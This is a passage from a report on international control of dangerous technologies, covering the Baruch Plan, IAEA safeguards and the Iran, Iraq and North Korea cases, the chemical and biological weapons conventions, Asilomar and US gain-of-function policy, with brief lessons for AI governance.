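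Even while the United States alone had the atomic bomb, it couldn't easily impose a control system on a large rival. Some Americans wanted to do so by force. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government held back because the public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, and planners had few bombs and little idea where the Soviet plants were.

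### Why the plan failed

Many accounts blame the plan's failure on the order of steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's order was just as lopsided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident that nobody else was building them.

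A mixed schedule might have shared the risk more evenly. For instance, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began. The deeper difficulty was that inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found the plants that American bombers would need to hit. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

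Much of the argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise. But dropping the veto clause would not have produced an agreement, because the Soviet Union also objected to inspections and to the continued production of American bombs.

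A more convincing explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* cites Soviet documents showing that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet programme, and their exposure gave Americans another reason to distrust the Soviet Union, though historians disagree about how much this affected US policy.

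This explanation is also incomplete, because nobody formally offered Stalin the consultants' original version, though Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in it. Stalin might well have refused it too, but his rejection of Baruch's terms doesn't prove he would have.

American domestic politics partly explains why he received those terms. Truman appointed Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Meanwhile, the scientists who favoured international control were spending much of their time on a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians would run atomic energy. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up.

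By mid-1946 the US administration had stopped hoping for an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer later said the plan had been "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". This insincerity looks more like a result of the other problems than a separate cause. Each government expected the other to refuse, so it gained more by looking reasonable than by making a concession.

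Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have made the difference. The changes they think might have done so are drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. Wu puts more blame on American diplomacy for relying too much on a technical design and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Both accounts may be right, since better diplomacy could have produced a fairer offer, but probably not one that Stalin would have accepted.

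### What one failed case can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for future technologies, especially AI. Radical proposals can become official policy when a technology seems dangerous enough. Their supporters will have different motives, and the support of realists may be crucial. Secrecy, public opinion and technical experts will all affect the debate. Policymakers will mostly act without a clear plan. A workable agreement is difficult to reach, and even trying for one carries risks.

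In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally proposed handing the technology to an international body. This shows that such an offer is possible, though it is less clear that the United States would have gone through with it. Secrecy also muddled the country's own planning. A US war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, because the planners were not told the real number.

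The same case is much weaker evidence about what usually happens, or about which obstacle a negotiator should remove first. If several causes could each have made the plan fail alone, we can't tell from its failure how much each one mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their sample is one case, and suggest learning from the many decisions within the episode instead of from its outcome. That helps, but the same few people made many of those decisions, under the same pressures. Historians also know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

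Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and atomic energy. Private companies develop AI, much of the science is public, and AI was already valuable across the economy when the two wrote in 2021, while nobody was selling atomic power in 1946. They also think nuclear activity is easier to verify. But they judged today's great powers to be less completely opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were, which could make AI easier to govern.

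The consultants' design may be more useful than the diplomacy for modern plans for joint ownership. The design depended on a scarce input and on a stable line between safe and dangerous work. The line was in doubt within weeks and the scarcity within about a decade, so even a treaty signed by everyone in 1946 would soon have needed rewriting.

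## Inspectors for nuclear material and chemicals

The consultants behind the 1946 plan thought inspections were hopeless if nations kept owning their atomic plants, but governments later tried them anyway. The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of a speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. It doesn't run mines or power stations. Wasil and colleagues count 178 member states, and 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. In its first decade, the agency mostly checked individual reactors and fuel shipments, often because the exporting country insisted on it. A 1968 treaty greatly expanded its role.

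### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, these members keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, with help from countries that already have the technology. All members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

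The treaty's bargain is unequal because inspectors check the promise not to build bombs, while the promise to disarm has neither inspectors nor a deadline. The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA into selected facilities only, and can withdraw material from its oversight. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the agency checks only particular facilities and items (NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The agency therefore has its widest rights in countries that have no bombs. That makes some sense if the aim is to prevent more countries from getting them, but members without nuclear weapons have complained about the inequality from the start.

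Around 190 states have joined nonetheless. Many probably didn't want to build a bomb as long as their neighbours weren't building one, and inspections give them some assurance of that.

The treaty does not forbid members from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, activities that the 1946 plan would have taken away from nations. A country can therefore legally come within weeks or months of a bomb, as long as it declares what it is doing. Inspectors can't prevent this, but they are supposed to detect the last step early enough for other governments to react.

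### How the checking works

The IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, together called safeguards, to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Each state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors then compare each plant with its declared design, since an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring points.

Each plant also keeps accounts, rather like a bank's. Every so often the operator takes stock of everything and works out the balance:

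material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant's records of its nuclear material rarely match the measured amount exactly, because some material sticks to the inside of pipes, some goes out with the waste, and no instrument is perfectly accurate. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

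Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If an inspector has measured a container and sealed it, nobody needs to measure it again until the seal is broken. Cameras cover places that are awkward to seal, such as the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools. The agency calls an unbroken chain of such evidence "continuity of knowledge". If the chain breaks, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may not be able to reconstruct what happened in the meantime.

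If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors. The board can then find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council.

### How much, and how soon

The agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity" to judge how large a loss matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's glossary, which defines this as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount allows for material lost during manufacture. It is a planning figure, and a skilled designer may need less (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium).

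The agency also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it should be able to detect a diversion. These roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the calculation assumes that the state has already built the facilities, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and tested the non-nuclear components.

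| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals are easy to meet at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that an inspector can count, but much harder at a plant that dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium.

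Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate, with a measurement error of 1%. The uncertainty in the annual balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could remove enough plutonium for several bombs and the accounts would still look normal.

Losses are even harder to detect if the inspectors want to avoid false accusations. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation (a typical size for a random error) and they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they can't raise the alarm until about 132 kg seems to be missing. The real loss would have to be about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the agency's measure, to have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm. To detect a loss of 8 kg equally reliably, the plant would have to measure its annual throughput to within about 0.03%.

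Taking stock every month helps, but not enough. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the monthly uncertainty is under 7 kg. A thief could still take 2 kg each month, which would be hidden by measurement error and add up to three significant quantities a year. If the same miscalibrated instrument causes the error every month, the twelve errors add up to 80 kg again.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than expected after about 25 years of operation. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and to overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. There was no sign of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. The agency therefore also needs cameras, seals, its own measuring equipment and inspectors on site at such a plant. These help show whether anybody opened a container or moved material by an undeclared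 route, which is easier to establish than whether any plutonium is missing.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

All of this concerns material that a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT from the beginning, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than they had anywhere else, and they discovered a bomb programme that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

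Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that the United States used in the Manhattan Project and then dropped as inefficient. Few analysts were looking for it. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle, but the inspectors in Iraq missed one that used this obsolete method. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress, describes how the aftermath of the war showed the limits of the safeguards system.

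The main fix was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that detect microscopic particles of uranium. Cleaning a building thoroughly enough to defeat this test is very difficult.

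The agency also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one plant at a time. By the end of 2019, it had drawn up tailored plans for 131 states, which held 97% of the nuclear material under full safeguards (IAEA, 2020). If the agency finds no problems in a country under the Additional Protocol, it may carry out fewer routine inspections there, which is one reason for countries to accept the protocol.

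States don't have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Around 2021, the agency counted 136 states where it was in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The countries that other governments worry about most are also the most likely to refuse it.

Accurate inspections do not help if governments are unwilling to believe the results, as happened in Iraq in 2003. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and in March they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly on the grounds that Iraq had revived its programme. Their own search teams later found that the inspectors had been right.

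### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't allow inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so the inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the process. North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect.

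In some ways this was the system's best performance, because a small team with limited access caught a false declaration within months. But the IAEA couldn't force North Korea to let it into the waste sites, and the Security Council only urged the country to cooperate.

A deal with the United States in 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only when North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than three years after the withdrawal.

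The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire nuclear technology as a member in good standing, then leave and keep it. Governments still dispute whether North Korea left validly. The European Union insists in its *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly that the country can never have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. That position has had no visible effect on North Korea's arsenal, which the IAEA now has to monitor from outside the country.

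### Iran before and after the attacks

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. The IAEA investigated, its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying with it.

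Inspectors lost much of their access in Iran well before any bombs fell. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) records that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors have not visited its centrifuge workshops since then. In the same month, Iran also stopped following a rule that requires states to supply design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An older version of the rule required this information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

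On June 12, 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. What they have been able to see since then has changed with the fighting:

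- Until June 2025, inspectors regularly measured the declared stock. The agency's estimate for uranium enriched up to 60% was 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg and worked out the rest from operating records.
- Between August 2025 and February 2026, they visited all 13 declared facilities that the bombing had missed, except for a power station in the early stages of construction. They didn't get into any of the eight damaged ones, or the new plant at Isfahan.
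- On February 28, 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped completely. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on June 1, and again in September, but went nowhere else.

The agency has had to buy satellite pictures of the other sites. Early in 2026 these showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Pictures taken after the February attacks showed damage to the entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Satellite pictures can't show what a vehicle is carrying. The agency can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is, or whether any plant is still enriching. It also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan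 plant is, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November.

The missing uranium matters because it is highly enriched. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities, and it needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in* (2026)). Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for a year and a half.

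On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency's statute had required this step since the finding of June 2025. Russia and China voted against it. Either can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely.

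Iran's foreign ministry told state television that the country's supposed non-compliance stems from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security* (2026)). The attacks can't explain the original finding, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had been investigating for years. They are a better explanation for Iran's refusals since then. Iran told the agency in November that it couldn't discuss monitoring while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its programme.

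The Western governments answer that inspectors are ready to return and face no technical obstacle (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The agency holds that a state can't make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats, which seems legally right. But an accurate report on where the uranium is would also be useful to anyone who wanted to bomb it, and journalists quote the agency's confidential reports on the day it circulates them. Even an inspectorate that promises to keep secrets can't guarantee that nobody will attack. Soviet officials had a similar reason to dislike inspection in 1946.

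Inspectors knew the size of the declared stock to within a few kilograms until the day of the first attack, so this was hardly a failure of measurement. The bombing wrecked the enrichment plants and ended the measurements, so other governments now know less about the most dangerous material than before.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Chemical weapons present a different problem because their ingredients are widely used in industry. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in large quantities to make plastics. Banning phosgene would close factories around the world, but a treaty that listed only chemicals with no civilian use would omit phosgene and any chemical not yet invented.

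The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids both problems with a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can therefore legally keep a tank of chlorine, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists.

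An inspector can't observe a purpose directly, so the convention also has three lists, or schedules, that determine which chemicals states must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit.

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical and protective purposes.
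- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are dangerous, or close to being weapons, and have modest commercial uses. For instance, thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

Members can update the schedules, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, more than a year after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. The general purpose criterion already banned Novichoks as weapons, but adding them to the schedules meant that states also had to declare them.

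The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states and an elected Executive Council of 41, inspects chemical plants. Before the Covid pandemic it carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. Inspectors compare a plant's records with its declaration, look at the equipment and may take samples. They also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of these plants to weapons production fairly quickly. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, so inspectors rarely visit most of them.

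The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits can't settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. Inspectors may arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment, negotiate over which rooms inspectors see, and take several days before letting them inside the perimeter.

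No state has ever used this power, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used those days to clean up, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect a challenge in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost thirty years without one, a government planning to cheat probably doesn't worry about it much.

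### The declared stockpiles and Syria

The convention's biggest achievement is the destruction of old weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American, and OPCW inspectors watched as workers burned or neutralised it. The original deadline was 2007, but the work took much longer because it was dangerous and expensive and people living nearby often objected to incinerators. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon in Kentucky on July 7, 2023.

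These figures cover only declared weapons. Syria is the best-documented example of how declared and actual stocks can differ. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and more than 1,400 by the US government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange a deal for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes. The last of it left the country by ship in June 2014, during the civil war, and contractors had destroyed all of it by January 2016.

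Inspectors noticed gaps in the declaration almost immediately, and Syria kept changing its account. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation the authority to name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria.

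The situation changed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on July 9, 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), by consensus according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in the country since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The old government had never declared the weapons that Syria is now destroying, according to the Syrian state news agency (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026).

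The 2013 deal did remove about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that the army could otherwise have used, and most of the chemical attacks reported afterwards involved chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. But inspectors could check only what Syria showed them, and for more than ten years it hid the rest.

### Counting, surprise and enforcement

Nuclear material is easier for inspectors to count than chemicals. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, radioactive and expensive to make, and even a few kilograms matter. Chemical inspectors can count the chemical shells in a bunker until all of them have been removed. In a working factory, though, reactions turn the ingredients into other substances, and a large plant could lose a tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical within its normal margin of error. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the plant makes sense for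 its stated business.

Chemical inspectors have broader formal rights than nuclear inspectors. The United States and Russia must accept OPCW inspections on the same terms as everyone else, whereas under the NPT they choose which civilian facilities to offer. How much warning a country gets depends on the type of inspection.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | From a week's notice to none, depending on the material and the agreement | 48 hours' notice at Schedule 2 plants, five days at Schedule 3 plants |
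| Visits to undeclared places | 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol; otherwise a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993 | Challenge inspection with 12 hours' notice, never used |
| Penalties of its own | Can cut off technical help and suspend membership rights | Can suspend voting and other rights |
| Stronger measures | UN Security Council | UN Security Council |

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can force a determined government to admit inspectors. The IAEA's reports led to sanctions on Iran from 2006 because all five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed, and they don't agree now. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013 because the United States threatened air strikes and Russia pressed it to accept a deal.

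The rules are hardest to enforce against the permanent members of the Security Council. The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed its own sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election. Wasil notes that there was no official OPCW investigation into the alleged violations, and if one had found against Russia, Russia could have vetoed any penalty in the Security Council.

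## Biology: a treaty without inspectors and rules for risky research

Biological weapons have been illegal to possess for longer than chemical weapons, but no international inspectorate looks for them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Before that, countries had only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using such weapons in war but not making them. Wasil and colleagues count 187 members of the BWC.

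### What the convention bans

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to spread them. Like the general purpose criterion in the later chemical treaty, this rule depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule also covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972, when the convention opened for signature.

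The same flexibility makes cheating hard to prove, because vaccine research and weapons research share many steps. Inspectors also couldn't rely on records of how much material a country holds, as the IAEA does for plutonium. Bacteria multiply, so the size of a country's stock is a poor predictor of what it could produce a few weeks later.

The negotiators left out an inspectorate partly because of these difficulties and partly for political reasons. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints, but the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection and the negotiators dropped the idea from the final text. The United States accepted this. President Nixon had already renounced the country's biological weapons, and many officials thought such weapons were of little use to a nuclear power.

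A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Since 1987 members have also had to send annual reports on their biodefence programmes, research centres, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports, and many members don't send one.

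### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians. In 1973, a year after signing, it began a secret weapons programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it ready for delivery by intercontinental missile.

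In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly voiced its suspicion of the real cause, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site, and some prominent Western scientists found the meat story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Western governments learned the programme's scale mainly from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

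Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting for the failure to detect all this. It is hard to know whether inspectors would have done better, but some evidence suggests they might have. After Pasechnik's defection, the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms, but they left convinced that the work was offensive. In 1995, UN inspectors found that Iraq couldn't account for many tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium, and Iraq then admitted to having had a weapons programme. Both groups already had good reason to be suspicious, though, and the inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any country is likely to accept voluntarily.

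### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. A second group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995, and by 2001 its chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required each member to declare its biodefence programmes and certain high-security laboratories. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations on request.

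The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also feared that inspectors would learn companies' trade secrets. These objections are compatible, because inspectors would mostly have visited honest companies and laboratories, while a cheat could have worked somewhere else. The draft's supporters replied that it would at least have made cheating riskier. The United States was probably right that the protocol was weak, but it didn't offer a binding alternative, so the convention was left without any verification.

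The convention's permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit, which dates from 2006 and has three full-time employees, according to Wasil and colleagues. In 2022 the member states agreed to add a fourth. By comparison, the OPCW employs about 500 people.

At the same 2022 meeting, the members set up a working group to recommend improvements, including on verification, before a review conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the group's session in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a body that would follow scientific developments. They remained far apart on trade, because some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse exports. After the session, five days of negotiation remained, and the members decide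 by consensus.

When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a message that the convention still has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The US position may have shifted somewhat. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. It is unclear how such a system would find an undeclared laboratory, which was Mahley's objection to the protocol.

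### Asilomar

The convention deals with states that want weapons. Scientists worried about a different danger in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. They often used a strain of a human gut bacterium, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better. The committee couldn't compel anyone, but researchers seem to have complied.

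In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to put off a few experiments but let most of the work go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed specially built rooms that kept air and microbes in. The scientists also proposed using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Hardly anyone had data on the risks, so they expected to revise the scheme.

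The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. It made compliance a condition of its grants, so it didn't need a new law. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee, and a university that ignored the rules could lose its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, used altered genes to treat two patients abroad without the required approval, and he lost some of his federal funding. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

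Fifty years later, compliance with the guidelines is still a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026), but the agency may soon replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a broader policy that would also cover unaltered disease-causing organisms. The policy would apply to all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project.

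### Can scientists govern themselves?

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. The researchers identified a possible danger in their own work before it had hurt anyone, stopped, and wrote rules that proved workable. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA in the way they feared. It is also to their credit that the rules became looser as evidence came in, the kind of correction Collingridge wanted.

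But the conditions were unusually favourable. The field was small, most American researchers in it depended on the same funder, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The scientists also had selfish reasons to act, since they feared Congress would legislate if they didn't, and lawyers at the meeting warned them they could be sued for accidents. They governed themselves for only a year or two before NIH took over. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause and can draft sensible safety rules, but the rules lasted because a government agency controlled the money.

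Critics also fault the organisers for keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This was practical, since a meeting of a few days was more likely to agree on laboratory safety than on war or human nature. But the omission looks worse in hindsight. Containment rules protect against accidents but not against deliberate harm, and Biopreparat was already setting out to use the new genetics in weapons when the BWC took effect a month after the meeting.

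The public was missing too, apart from some journalists and a few lawyers. The scientists therefore decided what counted as an acceptable risk to people who had no say in it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and asked a board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to review it. After months of hearings, the board let the research proceed with a few extra safeguards, so giving the public a say took longer but didn't end the research.

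### From bird flu to the 2026 ban

A dispute over influenza research made weapons and accidents part of the same debate. In 2011, NIH-funded teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details in case someone copied the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

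The board saw the results too late for censoring the papers to do much, because the viruses already existed and the researchers had discussed them with colleagues. US policy has since tried to identify such "gain-of-function" research (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities) before it begins.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies must review projects that involve any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and any of seven kinds of experiment. |
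| 2014 | Universities must do similar reviews. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stops funding some work on influenza, SARS and MERS. |
| 2017 | The pause ends. The health department reviews projects that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, but few projects go through this review. |
| 2024 | A new policy combines the earlier rules and covers more pathogens. It is due to start on May 6, 2025. |

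On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warned that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

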